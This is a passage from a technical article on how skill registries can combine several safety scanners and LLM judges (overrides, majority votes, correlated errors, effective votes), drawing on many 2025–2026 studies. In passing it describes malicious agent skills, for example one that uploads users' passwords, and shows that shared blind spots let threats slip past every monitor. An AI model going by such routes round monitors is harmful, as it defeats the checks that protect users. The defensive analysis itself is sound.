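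This argument applies only to the specialist's flag. In the mixture with 1% specialist threats, a lone critical flag from one of the other four classifiers would still need a cost ratio of about 1,450 to justify an override. Specialisation therefore doesn't justify letting every classifier override the rest. The case for the critical override depends on either very unequal costs or a division of labour, as when one scanner checks code and another checks instructions. With a division of labour, it makes sense to give override power only to classifiers that can detect something the others can't.

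### Why not use the weighted sum itself?

The critical override is a weighted sum with three points for a critical flag, one for a lesser flag and a cutoff of three. An engineer could reasonably object that these weights are guesses, and that correct weights would let one critical flag decide the verdict when, and only when, the evidence and the consequences of error justified it. This objection is right for independent classifiers with known error rates, where Neyman and Pearson's proof means that no fixed rule can beat a correctly weighted sum.

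But specialists break the assumption of independence. When some threats are visible to all five classifiers and others to only one, an all-clear from one generalist makes an all-clear from another more likely, even among threats. Chair and Varshney's sum leaves out this dependence and uses each classifier's average miss rate, so it undervalues the lone critical flag in the situation where an override is most useful. In the mixture with 1% specialist threats, it would give the flag a combined ratio of 0.81 instead of the correct 4.7. It would then block only at cost ratios above about 1,240, although blocking is already the better choice above 213. With 10% specialist threats, its estimate would be too low by a factor of nearly 16.

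*Optimal Data Fusion of Correlated Local Decisions in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems* gives a more complete formula that can correct this. It extends Chair and Varshney's rule by adding correlations of every order, meaning between pairs of detectors, groups of three, and so on. For five classifiers that return only "flag" or "safe", there are 26 such correlations among threats and another 26 among harmless items. They would be hard to estimate from a registry with only a few hundred confirmed threats, especially the correlations involving four or five classifiers.

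Even the simple weights are hard to estimate. *Decision Fusion with Unknown Sensor Detection Probability* (2013) explains that engineers can work out a sensor's false alarm rate from its threshold and the noise, but its detection rate depends on unknown features of the event. Similarly, a registry can test scanners on many harmless skills but can't measure how well they will detect attacks nobody has invented yet. The weight of an all-clear depends on that unknown detection rate. If a new attack gets past four classifiers that used to catch 80% of threats, the sum still counts their all-clears as strong evidence of safety. A fixed override still blocks the attack if the fifth classifier flags it as critical.

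The weight of a critical flag is also uncertain because false critical flags are rare, so a test may not produce any. In the running example, a classifier calls one harmless item in 1,000 critical. A registry that tests it on 1,000 harmless skills has a 37% chance of seeing no false critical flags. The estimated ratio would then be infinite, and every critical flag from that classifier would be decisive. Abdelkader and colleagues note that the formula has finite logarithms only when the probabilities lie strictly between zero and one. The same problem is more dangerous for all-clears. If a classifier happened to catch every threat in a small test, its "safe" verdict would have infinite weight and could release an item that all the others had flagged. Engineers can prevent both errors by limiting the weights, but they have to choose the limits themselves.

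Some systems learn the weights while running. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* describes a method that estimates each detector's error rates without knowing the correct answers, by comparing its decisions with the combined decision of the others. This could work well for detectors that all look for the same thing, but it would penalise a specialist. Whenever the specialist correctly flagged an attack the others missed, the method could count that flag as a false alarm and lower the specialist's weight.

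Researchers who work with sensors often choose a simpler rule for these reasons. For example, *Distributed Detection of a Non-cooperative Target via Generalized Locally-optimum Approaches* (2016) considers a target whose strength and position are unknown, so the optimal weights can't be calculated. It also considers counting detections, which requires no information about individual sensors. This is a precedent for using a fixed rule when good estimates are unavailable, but it doesn't support the critical override, because a counting rule treats every detection alike and a lone critical flag would usually be outvoted.

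A fixed rule is also easier to audit. Given five verdicts, anyone can check whether one was critical and tell the developer which finding caused the block. To check a weighted sum, an auditor needs the weights and threshold used that day, and may have to explain why the same verdicts led to a different decision a month earlier. But a registry can easily apply the override without examining its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) lists what the optimal rule requires, which is the sensors' error rates, the prior probabilities and how bad each kind of error is. A registry that adopts the override without estimating these is still making implicit assumptions about all of them.

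The sum can therefore be more useful for choosing a fixed rule than for making each decision. A registry can calculate how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a lone critical flag from each scanner to justify blocking, then repeat the calculation with pessimistic and optimistic error rates. If blocking is justified across the whole range, a fixed override for that scanner gives the same decision as the sum and is simpler to run. If small changes in the estimates change the answer, neither method justifies letting that scanner decide alone.

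## Do separate classifiers make separate mistakes?

Most of the calculations so far assumed that classifiers err independently. Without this assumption, the bounds were too wide to help us choose a rule. To narrow them, we need to know how often classifiers err on the same inputs.

Suppose two classifiers miss shares *p₁* and *p₂* of threats. The chance that both miss the same threat is

```
P(both miss) = p₁ × p₂ + r × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))
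```

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss threats independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply this identity to safeguards stacked around a chat model. It follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds exactly for any two classifiers that judge the same items.

If each classifier misses 20% of threats, the product of their miss rates is 0.04 and the square root is 0.16. Together they miss 4% of threats if they are independent and 4% + 0.5 × 16% = 12% if *r* is 0.5. Adding the second classifier therefore stops another 8% of threats if *r* is 0.5, half the 16% it would stop under independence.

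The same formula works for false alarms. If two classifiers each wrongly flag 2% of harmless items, they both flag the same harmless item 0.04% of the time when their errors are independent and 1.02% of the time when their errors correlate at *r* = 0.5. The any-flag rule's false positive rate is the sum of the two rates minus this overlap, so the correlation lowers it from 3.96% to 2.98%.

When classifiers share their errors, letting one critical flag decide likewise catches fewer threats but raises fewer false alarms. With two classifiers from the running example, correlation lowers the chance of at least one critical flag from 64% to 52% on a threat, and from 0.20% to 0.15% on a harmless item.

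### The effective number of votes

For more than two classifiers, researchers often summarise the overlap with a formula from survey statistics:

```
effective number of votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)
```

Here *r* is the average correlation between errors over all pairs of classifiers. Averaging *n* independent errors divides their variance by *n*. If the errors are correlated, averaging divides the variance only by this smaller number, which is how many independent classifiers would give the same reduction.

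At *r* = 0.4, five classifiers provide 1.9 effective votes, ten provide 2.2 and a hundred provide 2.5. The number approaches 1/*r* as *n* grows, so no panel with that correlation can exceed 2.5 effective votes. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise a five-classifier panel to 2.8 effective votes, which is more than adding 95 classifiers at the original correlation would achieve.

The formula describes how much information is lost to overlap. It doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026, *Agreement Overstates Evidence*).

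### What researchers have measured

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer. For 71 models answering 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard, the average was 60%, against 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. For 349 models answering 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, it was 42%, against 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.9% of the Helm questions that both got wrong.

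Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more wrong answers. More accurate models also shared more wrong answers, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. A buyer who picks the best model from each of several vendors may therefore get models that make very similar mistakes.

These percentages don't apply directly to safety classifiers. A classifier that returns only "safe" or "unsafe" has one way to be wrong about an item, so two wrong verdicts on the same item always agree. We need to know how often both classifiers are wrong at once.

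*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlate among LLM judges, which are language models that grade or label text in place of people. Nine judges from seven model families read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority label of 100 human annotators counted as correct. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 judges with independent errors. The first five judges alone were equivalent to 1.96.

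All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. Kohli estimated that a majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

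Ambiguous items don't seem to fully explain the overlap in the judges' mistakes. Human annotators often disagreed too, but on the 179 items where at least 80% of them agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some of the overlap could still come from items that are hard for models in particular, because human disagreement is an imperfect guide to what models find hard.

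Larger panels have hardly done better. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) ran 32 judges on similar language tasks and found that the panel was worth 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. They also had a different panel of 32 label 1,000 reader comments as toxic or not, a task closer to safety classification. That panel was worth only 1.68 effective votes, which implies an average correlation of about 0.58. The comments were split equally among five levels of toxicity, so the sample contained many more borderline cases than a typical comment section would.

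Hossain and colleagues found a lower correlation, 0.21, among ten judges built from five small open-weight models with two prompts each. When choosing the better of two answers, the ten judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes. But the correlation among three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) was 0.56. These models were right 91% to 93% of the time, yet they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Their correlation was 0.60 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of preferences about safety.

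We have less evidence about dedicated safety classifiers. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares three guard models using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when two classifiers always agree. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard reached 0.60, but Llama Guard reached only 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. We can't use these figures as error correlations in the formula, because they also count agreement when both classifiers are right. Alotaibi and Ahmed found correlated failures among seven layered safeguards, but no pair's failures were measurably more correlated than those in two repeated tests of the same unprotected model.

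### Different vendors or different methods?

Sampling the same model several times adds almost no accuracy. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, built juries this way and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models on one benchmark. The smallest Qwen3 model was right 46.3% of the time alone and 48.2% as a jury of five.

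Choosing models from different families helps a little more. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations that checked labels for online shopping data were worth about 2.6 independent votes. Adding a new model family helped more than adding a new prompt for a family already in use. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 models from eight families that answer questions about images, and found that they were worth 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. The table shows the average error correlations from four studies and what they would mean for a panel of five.

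| Study | Same family or provider | Different ones | Effective votes of five classifiers, same → different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 | 1.6 → 2.1 |
| Bugaud | 0.67 | 0.53 | 1.4 → 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models only | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.9 → 1.9 |

Changing vendors adds at most half a vote in these comparisons. Each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60.

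Mixing strong and weak models lowers the correlation more, but a weak classifier can make different mistakes simply because it makes so many. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.07 between leading models and small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised majority accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%.

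A panel of judges can sometimes gain diversity without losing accuracy. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two. They found replacements that raised both accuracy and a measure of diversity on all four of their datasets. Individually, the removed judges ranked in the top six and their replacements ranked 15th or lower.

Another option is to give each family one vote, so that five models from one family can't outvote everyone else. Bugaud found that on 1.5% to 6.5% of questions, the best model was right but the ordinary weighted vote was wrong. Voting by family raised accuracy on those questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. A version that gave stronger families more weight improved overall accuracy on two benchmarks but lowered it on a third, where the largest family was unusually good at reading text in images. A similar precaution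 for the critical override would be to count two critical flags from scanners built on the same model as little more than one.

All these panel studies gave every judge the same items, so they don't measure how much a registry gains by giving its classifiers different inputs. That gain could well be larger, since models that read only a skill's description all miss a harmful script, whoever built them. A scanner that runs the script in an isolated environment observes behaviour the description may not mention. Its misses would have other causes, such as malware that waits for a certain date.

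Classifiers can also disagree because their policies differ. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* connects Llama Guard's low agreement with the other two guard models to Llama Guard's list of harms, which emphasises privacy and intellectual property. This disagreement is useful if those harms matter to the registry. Otherwise, it mainly adds unwanted flags. Low overlap among skill scanners calls for the same caution, because the scanners may be catching different threats or raising different false alarms.

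### How shared mistakes change the choice of rule

Suppose every pair of classifiers in the running example has a correlation of 0.4, close to Kohli's figure, for each type of verdict and on both threats and harmless items. Pairwise correlations don't determine the joint distribution of all five verdicts, so we need another assumption. Yang and colleagues used a beta-binomial model, in which items vary in difficulty and judges err independently once the difficulty is fixed. It predicted the accuracy of their repeated-sample juries to within two percentage points, while assuming independence typically gave errors of eight or nine points.

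In this model, each miss makes the next one more likely. The first classifier misses 20% of threats, the second misses 52% of those, and so on:

```
all five miss = 0.20 × 0.52 × 0.66 × 0.73 × 0.78 = 3.9%
```

Extending the model to critical flags, lesser flags and all-clears gives these results:

| Rule | Misses if independent | Misses at *r* = 0.4 | False positives if independent | False positives at *r* = 0.4 |
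|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5.8% | 16.7% | 0.008% | 1.4% |
| Two flags needed | 0.67% | 9.4% | 0.38% | 2.6% |
| Critical override | 1.6% | 9.3% | 0.51% | 1.6% |
| Any flag | 0.03% | 3.9% | 9.6% | 5.2% |

When classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, every rule misses more threats. The any-flag rule raises far fewer false alarms, but the override raises more. The chance of a critical flag on a harmless item falls from 0.50% to 0.26%, but non-critical false alarms coincide often enough to form majorities. The override still compares better with a majority vote than it did before. It catches 7.4 percentage points more threats than the vote, up from 4.2, and adds 0.2 points of false positives, down from 0.5.

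The override now also does better than the two-flag rule, which beat it under independence. When four classifiers miss many of the same threats, four all-clears are much weaker evidence of safety, so the combined likelihood ratio of one critical flag and four all-clears rises from 0.69 to 21. At a base rate of one threat in 1,000, blocking on that flag is justified once a miss is about 48 times as bad as a false block, compared with 1,440 times under independence. Two lesser flags with three all-clears have a ratio of only 2.3, because classifiers often wrongly flag the same harmless items.

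This reversal depends on false alarms being correlated as well as misses. If only the misses were correlated, the lone critical flag would have a ratio of 5.9 and the two lesser flags 7.8. A registry should therefore measure the two correlations separately. The judge studies mostly combine all errors into one figure, so a registry can't use them to determine which case it is in.

### When every classifier fails at once

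The average correlation doesn't determine how often all the classifiers miss the same threat. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves this for any group of three or more models.

We can see why by comparing two sets of threats. In the first, difficulty varies gradually, as in the beta-binomial model. In the second, 9.1% of threats use a trick that no classifier can recognise, and each classifier independently misses 12% of the rest. In both sets, every classifier misses 20% of threats, and the correlation between any two classifiers' misses is 0.4.

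| Number of classifiers | All miss, if difficulty varies gradually | All miss, if there is a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 5 | 3.9% | 9.1% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 9.1% |

The effective number of votes is the same in both columns, because it uses only the average correlation. Adding classifiers gradually solves the first problem but leaves the second almost unchanged.

Chen found signs of a shared blind spot in practice. All 67 models in one test were wrong on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), while a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Joint failures almost disappeared on multiple-choice science questions, where some model may guess correctly. A choice between "safe" and "unsafe" is closer to that format. But all nine of Kohli's judges still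 failed together on 5% of items, even though they had only three labels to choose from.

Hossain and colleagues found that when additional errors were concentrated in a small group of judges, the average measured correlation could fall even as majority decisions became less reliable.

A registry can't find a shared blind spot by watching for disagreement between its scanners. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error common to all of them. If every score is wrong by the same amount, the differences between the scores stay the same. The registry needs to test its scanners on threats confirmed in some other way, such as skills users reported after an attack, and count how many every scanner missed. If it tests 300 such threats and each is caught by at least one scanner, it can be 95% confident that the share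 of threats all the scanners miss is below about 1%, but only for attacks similar to those in the test.

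## What happens when several scanners judge the same items?

Some skill registries run several scanners on every skill, so we can compare the rules on real verdicts. These scanners also differ from one another more than the language-model judges on a panel do, since those judges all read the same text. On ClawHub, VirusTotal checks a skill's files for known malware, a static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns without running the code, and SkillSpector assesses the skill's instructions and declared capabilities.

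### Three scanners on ClawHub

Koc and colleagues compared these scanners on the 67,453 skills in their snapshot of 31 May 2026, counting a status of "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, VirusTotal 7.7% and the static analyser 6.6%.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31,853 | 47.2% |
| One | 29,153 | 43.2% |
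| Two | 5,979 | 8.9% |
| All three | 468 | 0.69% |

At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, and 81.9% of those skills had only one flag. SkillSpector produced 91% of these single flags.

Koc and colleagues also measured the agreement of each pair of scanners with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level:

```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

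The static analyser and SkillSpector gave the same answer, flag or no flag, on 55.1% of the skills. Two unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would agree on 51.1% by chance, so kappa is 0.040/0.489, or 0.082. This was the highest kappa of the three pairs, and the lowest was 0.045, for VirusTotal and SkillSpector.

SkillSpector's high flag rate explains part of this. Even if it had flagged every skill that the static analyser flagged, their kappa would have been only 0.14. But VirusTotal and the static analyser flagged similar numbers of skills, so their kappa could have reached 0.91. It was 0.054. The two scanners flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 344 expected by chance.

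Most skills are probably harmless, so these values mainly reflect how the scanners treat harmless skills, not whether they miss the same threats.

### What each rule would have blocked

ClawHub's final verdict was "clean" for 41,743 skills, "suspicious" for 25,504 and "malicious" for 206. Koc and colleagues report how many skills each scanner flagged in each group. They didn't test voting rules, so the results below are calculated from their counts.

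The any-flag rule is easy to work out. No scanner flagged 50 of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict, so the rule catches the other 156. For two-of-three voting, the counts give an upper limit:

```
flags on skills with a malicious verdict = 150 + 26 + 14 = 190
skills with at least one flag            = 206 − 50      = 156
flags beyond the first on each skill     = 190 − 156     = 34
```

Between 22 and 34 skills have two or more flags. The upper limit is 34 because a skill with two flags accounts for one of the 34 extra flags, and a skill with three accounts for two. The lower limit comes from VirusTotal and the static analyser. At least one of them flagged 154 of the skills with a malicious verdict, and their separate totals add up to 176, so both must have flagged 22.

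The same subtraction for clean skills gives 16,835 flags on 15,273 skills, so two-of-three voting blocks at most 1,562 of those skills. It blocks at least 1,094, because only 468 skills in the whole snapshot had three flags.

| Rule | Blocked, of 206 with a malicious verdict | Blocked, of 41,743 with a clean verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 22–34 (11–17%) | 1,094–1,562 (2.6–3.7%) |
| VirusTotal alone | 150 (73%) | 1,847 (4.4%) |
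| VirusTotal or static analyser | 154 (75%) | at most 3,202 (7.7%) |
| Any flag | 156 (76%) | 15,273 (37%) |

Two-of-three voting does badly here because the scanners look for different things and rarely flag the same skills. VirusTotal alone catches more than four times as many of the skills with a malicious verdict as two-of-three voting does, and it blocks only slightly more clean ones.

Letting the static analyser block skills as well would catch four more and block up to 1,355 more clean skills. Adding SkillSpector would catch another two but block at least 12,000 more clean skills. Based on these verdicts, VirusTotal is a reasonable candidate for an override, but SkillSpector isn't.

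SkillSpector's flags can still help people decide what to review. Koc and colleagues describe the flags as advisory, and they describe a "suspicious" verdict as advice to review a skill before trusting it. SkillSpector flagged 75% of the skills with that verdict, and for 56% it was the only scanner to do so.

We can't calculate the critical override's results from these counts, because they include flags of every severity. The override would block at least as many skills as the majority rule and at most as many as the any-flag rule, so it would catch between 22 and 156 of the skills with a malicious verdict and block between 1,094 and 15,273 clean ones. The exact numbers depend on how many of the lone flags are critical. Researchers could narrow these ranges with SkillSpector's severity ratings, which are in the published dataset.

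None of these percentages is a true detection rate. The language model GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts, and it received the scanners' outputs as input. A VirusTotal detection may have led the model to call a skill malicious, so VirusTotal's 73% could partly measure its influence on the model. A threat that the scanners and the model all missed counts as clean.

The "malicious" label also covers some policy violations. One of the 206 skills is openly meant to get browsers past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawHub can reasonably refuse to distribute it, but there is no particular reason for a malware scanner to flag it.

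### Checking the scanners against people

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) compared ClawHub's scanners (VirusTotal, a static analyser and a scanner based on a language model) with human judgement. Two annotators labelled 180 skills without seeing any scanner output, then discussed their disagreements. They flagged 69 skills.

The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators flagged and the worst caught 22%, with the sample weighted to represent the pool of 276 skills it was drawn from. The scanners therefore missed between 39% and 78%, whereas each classifier in the running example misses 20%. Xiong and Zhang concluded that neither a single scanner nor a majority vote could replace the human labels.

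This avoids the circularity in ClawHub's own verdicts, but the annotators flagged any skill with a definite concern that a person ought to review, which is a broader category than malicious skills. The pool also contained only skills whose current files exactly matched copies archived in March, so it may not resemble the rest of the registry.

### Five scanners on Skills.sh

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared five scanners on 27,111 skills from another registry, Skills.sh. The registry already used three of them (Agent Trust Hub, Snyk and Socket). The other two were Cisco's Skill Scanner and a classifier the researchers built on GPT-5.3. The study reports how many skills received one flag, two flags and so on, and adding up those counts shows how many skills each voting rule would have blocked.

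| Flags needed to block | Skills blocked | Share of 27,111 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (any flag) | 8,402 | 31.0% |
| 2 | 2,370 | 8.7% |
| 3 (majority) | 741 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 201 | 0.7% |
| 5 (unanimity to block) | 33 | 0.1% |

As on ClawHub, most flagged skills (72%) had only one flag. The GPT-5.3 classifier flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner flagged, but Cisco's scanner flagged only 10% of the skills that the classifier flagged. So the classifier must have flagged about three times as many skills as Cisco's scanner.

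The critical override would have blocked between 741 and 8,402 of the 27,111 skills. Holzbauer and colleagues had no reliable labels for these skills, so we don't know how many of the blocks would have been correct. If 0.3% of the skills were threats, matching the share of malicious verdicts on ClawHub, there would be only about 80 threats. Even if the any-flag rule caught all of them, about 99% of its blocks would be false alarms. For the majority rule, the figure would be at least 89%.

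False alarms multiply when a registry judges whole repositories, the project folders on GitHub that often contain several skills. In a wider set of 62,219 skills, not all of which had results from every scanner, 19.29% had a flag from at least one scanner, and 45.89% of the repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with skills that users had installed more than 1,000 times, the share was 61.40%. Blocking a repository because of one flagged skill applies the any-flag rule twice, first across scanners and then across skills.

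### Tests with confirmed labels

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MALSKILLS*, built a detector that connects evidence from a skill's instructions, scripts and configuration files. For example, it can link an instruction to collect diagnostic files with a script that uploads the user's passwords. It flagged 620 of 150,108 skills from seven registries. Two researchers reviewed every flagged skill, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 400 as malicious.

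Of those 400, 262 were in registries that already ran security checks: 230 on ClawHub, 25 on Skills Directory and 7 on Skills.sh. The checks hadn't kept these skills out, but scanners may have flagged some of them. Skills.sh shows scanner results to users as information about a skill, and ClawHub has changed what it blocks over time, so a stricter rule might have blocked some of the 262 based on flags they already had. The registries had not yet confirmed the findings when the study appeared.

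The detector's precision was 65% overall but ranged from 91% on ClawHub to 26% on Skills Directory. Its 220 false alarms were 0.15% of all the skills it scanned. On a benchmark of 100 malicious and 100 benign skills, it had wrongly flagged 5% of the benign ones. The false positive rate on a small benchmark can therefore be far from the rate in a real registry.

*MALSKILLS* also tested five existing tools on that benchmark. One of them, Skill-Sec-Scan, flagged 40 malicious skills and 50 benign ones. Nova-Proximity flagged 4 malicious skills and 25 benign ones, so a flag from it was evidence that a skill was harmless. An any-flag rule that included both tools would have blocked at least half of the benign skills. Adding a scanner to such a rule cannot increase missed threats, but scanners like these add mostly false alarms.

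Cisco's Skill Scanner was the best of the five existing tools. Two other studies tested it. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) used 80 malicious and 60 benign skills, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) used 65 malicious and 13 benign ones.

| Test of Cisco's scanner | Malicious skills missed | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
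| *MALSKILLS*, with GPT-5.3 | 4 of 97 (4%) | 22 of 94 (23%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, default settings | 7 of 80 (9%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, with a small language model | 12 of 80 (15%) | 40 of 60 (67%) |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 55 of 65 (85%) | 0 of 13 |

The tests used different settings and different attacks, and this scanner's miss rate ranged from 4% to 85%. A registry therefore can't assume that the scanner's likelihood ratio from one published test will hold for its own skills.

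In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with detectors trained on labelled examples. They combined 9,740 skills from public datasets. When they trained their strongest detector on some datasets and tested it on others, it still caught 95.6% of the malicious skills but flagged 62.4% of the benign ones. The ready-made scanners that rarely flagged benign skills caught only a small fraction of the malicious ones.

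Flag rates can also change within one registry. VirusTotal flagged 36% of the ClawHub skills with available results in Holzbauer and colleagues' data, but only 8% in Koc and colleagues' data from a few months later. ClawHub had grown in between, and VirusTotal may have changed how it judges skills. Under an any-flag rule, a change like that would alter the number of blocked skills severalfold, even if the rule stayed the same.

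### Combining evidence before the verdict

A registry can also give one classifier evidence from several sources and ask for a single verdict. Truong-Le and colleagues tested this by giving the same language-model system different evidence about each skill. The static evidence came from rules that match suspicious patterns. The dynamic evidence came from an AI agent that tried out each skill in an isolated environment and recorded what happened, including any dangerous steps it refused to take.

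| Evidence given to the system | Missed, of 80 malicious | Flagged, of 60 benign |
|---|---|---|
| Skill's contents | 26 | 21 |
| Contents and static evidence | 52 | 3 |
| Contents and dynamic evidence | 17 | 5 |
| All three | 12 | 5 |

Dynamic evidence reduced both kinds of error, which supports the idea that different inputs help more than different vendors. With static evidence alone, the system was far too reluctant to flag skills, but adding static evidence to dynamic evidence helped catch five more malicious ones. The researchers ran each skill only once in the isolated environment, so another run might give different results. They also took many of the benign skills from a public list without checking them independently.

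One of the five false alarms shows how an alarming finding can outweigh reassuring ones even without a formal override. The instructions in a skill for looking up research included downloading and running a vendor's installation script. The system's report described this command as a harmless setup step, and the dynamic risk score was 27.5, below the threshold of 35. But another finding in the same report labeled it remote code execution, with a confidence of 92, and the final verdict was "malware".

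### How often critical flags are right

The comparisons so far don't separate critical flags from lesser ones. Truong-Le and colleagues give only two examples involving severity. Cisco's scanner rated one malicious skill critical and marked it unsafe, but it marked another safe despite several medium findings. A rule based on severity could therefore differ from the scanner's own verdict.

Holzbauer and colleagues ran the largest check of severe flags. They selected skills that Cisco's scanner had rated high or critical and that their GPT-5.3 classifier had also flagged. They gave a language model extracts from each skill's repository and asked whether the skill fitted the project and whether the project looked malicious. Of the 2,887 cases they checked, 15 (0.52%) remained suspicious.

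If that is right, a severe flag was nearly always a false alarm here, even when a second classifier agreed. But the check mostly tests whether the repository looks suspicious, so an attacker could pass it by hiding a malicious skill in a respectable-looking project. The language model also read only a few hundred lines from each repository. Two researchers checked 18 repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but with a sample that small, as many as 15% of the repositories could be malicious. The study also doesn't report critical ratings separately from high ones.

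*Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), a library of skills for research, provides a smaller test that does isolate critical findings. Its maintainers checked all 33 critical findings from a July 2026 scan of 154 skills and report that none survived verification. In a later scan of 163 skills, 11 had at least one critical finding. Most of these findings came from three rules that flag a skill if it both connects to the internet and reads an environment variable, a setting that often holds a password or access key. A skill that logs in to a scientific database has to do both.

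A critical override would have blocked those 11 skills, or 6.7% of the library. If all the skills are harmless, a critical flag from this scanner has a likelihood ratio of at most 163/11, or about 15, even if the scanner flags every real threat as critical. The running example used a ratio of 400. At a base rate of 0.3%, a ratio of 15 means at most about 4% of skills with a critical flag are threats. This library is unlikely to be typical, because research skills often connect to outside services. Its maintainers were also judging their own work.

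Other scanners rarely use the "critical" label. *SkillsMetric* (2026) scored 138,133 skills and rated 0.004% of them critical, or about six. The researchers reviewed the highest-scoring skills by hand and found mostly legitimate security tools, such as software for testing a network's defences. The scan covered only each skill's SKILL.md file, so it would have missed threats in accompanying scripts.

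In *Scan Before You Install* (2026), a scanner reported 59 security weaknesses across 1,587 skills, and analysts confirmed 53 of them. They rated one of the confirmed weaknesses high, 11 medium and 41 low. Since they rated none critical, a critical-flag override based on their ratings would not have changed any verdicts.

The scanner used on the research library rated skills critical more than 1,000 times as often as the one in *SkillsMetric*. The two collections of skills differ, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. If a registry gave every scanner's critical flag the same power to block a skill, most blocks would therefore come from the scanner that applies the label most often.

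## How many objections should overrule a lenient majority?

The number of objections a minority veto should require depends on how the classifiers err. If they accept nearly everything, a few objections may be the only warning a registry gets.

In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of veto on language-model judges. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the 5,973 comments from six of the models and found that 453 (7.6%) were invalid because they suggested a wrong correction or referred to code that wasn't in the student's program.

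Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments, 53.5%, but also rejected 16.2% of the valid ones, more than any other judge.

A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. A veto by four of the 14 judges caught 30.9% and rejected 4.5% of the valid ones. Applied to all 5,973 comments, these rates give the following counts for the veto:

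| | Valid comments | Invalid comments |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 5,272 | 313 |
| Rejected | 248 | 140 |

### A small error can hide many mistakes

Jain and colleagues wanted to estimate what share of each model's comments was valid, not to filter the comments, so their main measure is the largest gap, across the six models, between the estimated and true shares. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in this measure.

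In the table, the veto accepts 93.5% of the comments, close to the 92.4% that are valid, but it misclassifies 561 comments. A rule that accepted every comment would misclassify only 453. As a filter, the veto is better than accepting everything only if wrongly accepting a comment is at least 1.8 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one.

The judges' missing votes also affected the comparison. In 9.7% of cases a judge returned no usable verdict, often because it misquoted the comment or changed the required format. A missing vote counted against the comment under the majority rule, which needed eight "valid" votes, but counted as acceptance under the veto, which needed four "invalid" votes. The researchers reduced the missing votes to 3.5% by matching misquoted comments to the originals and standardising the labels.

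| Largest error | 9.7% of votes missing | 3.5% of votes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | 14.8% | 4.8% |
| Veto by four | 4.4% | 2.8% |

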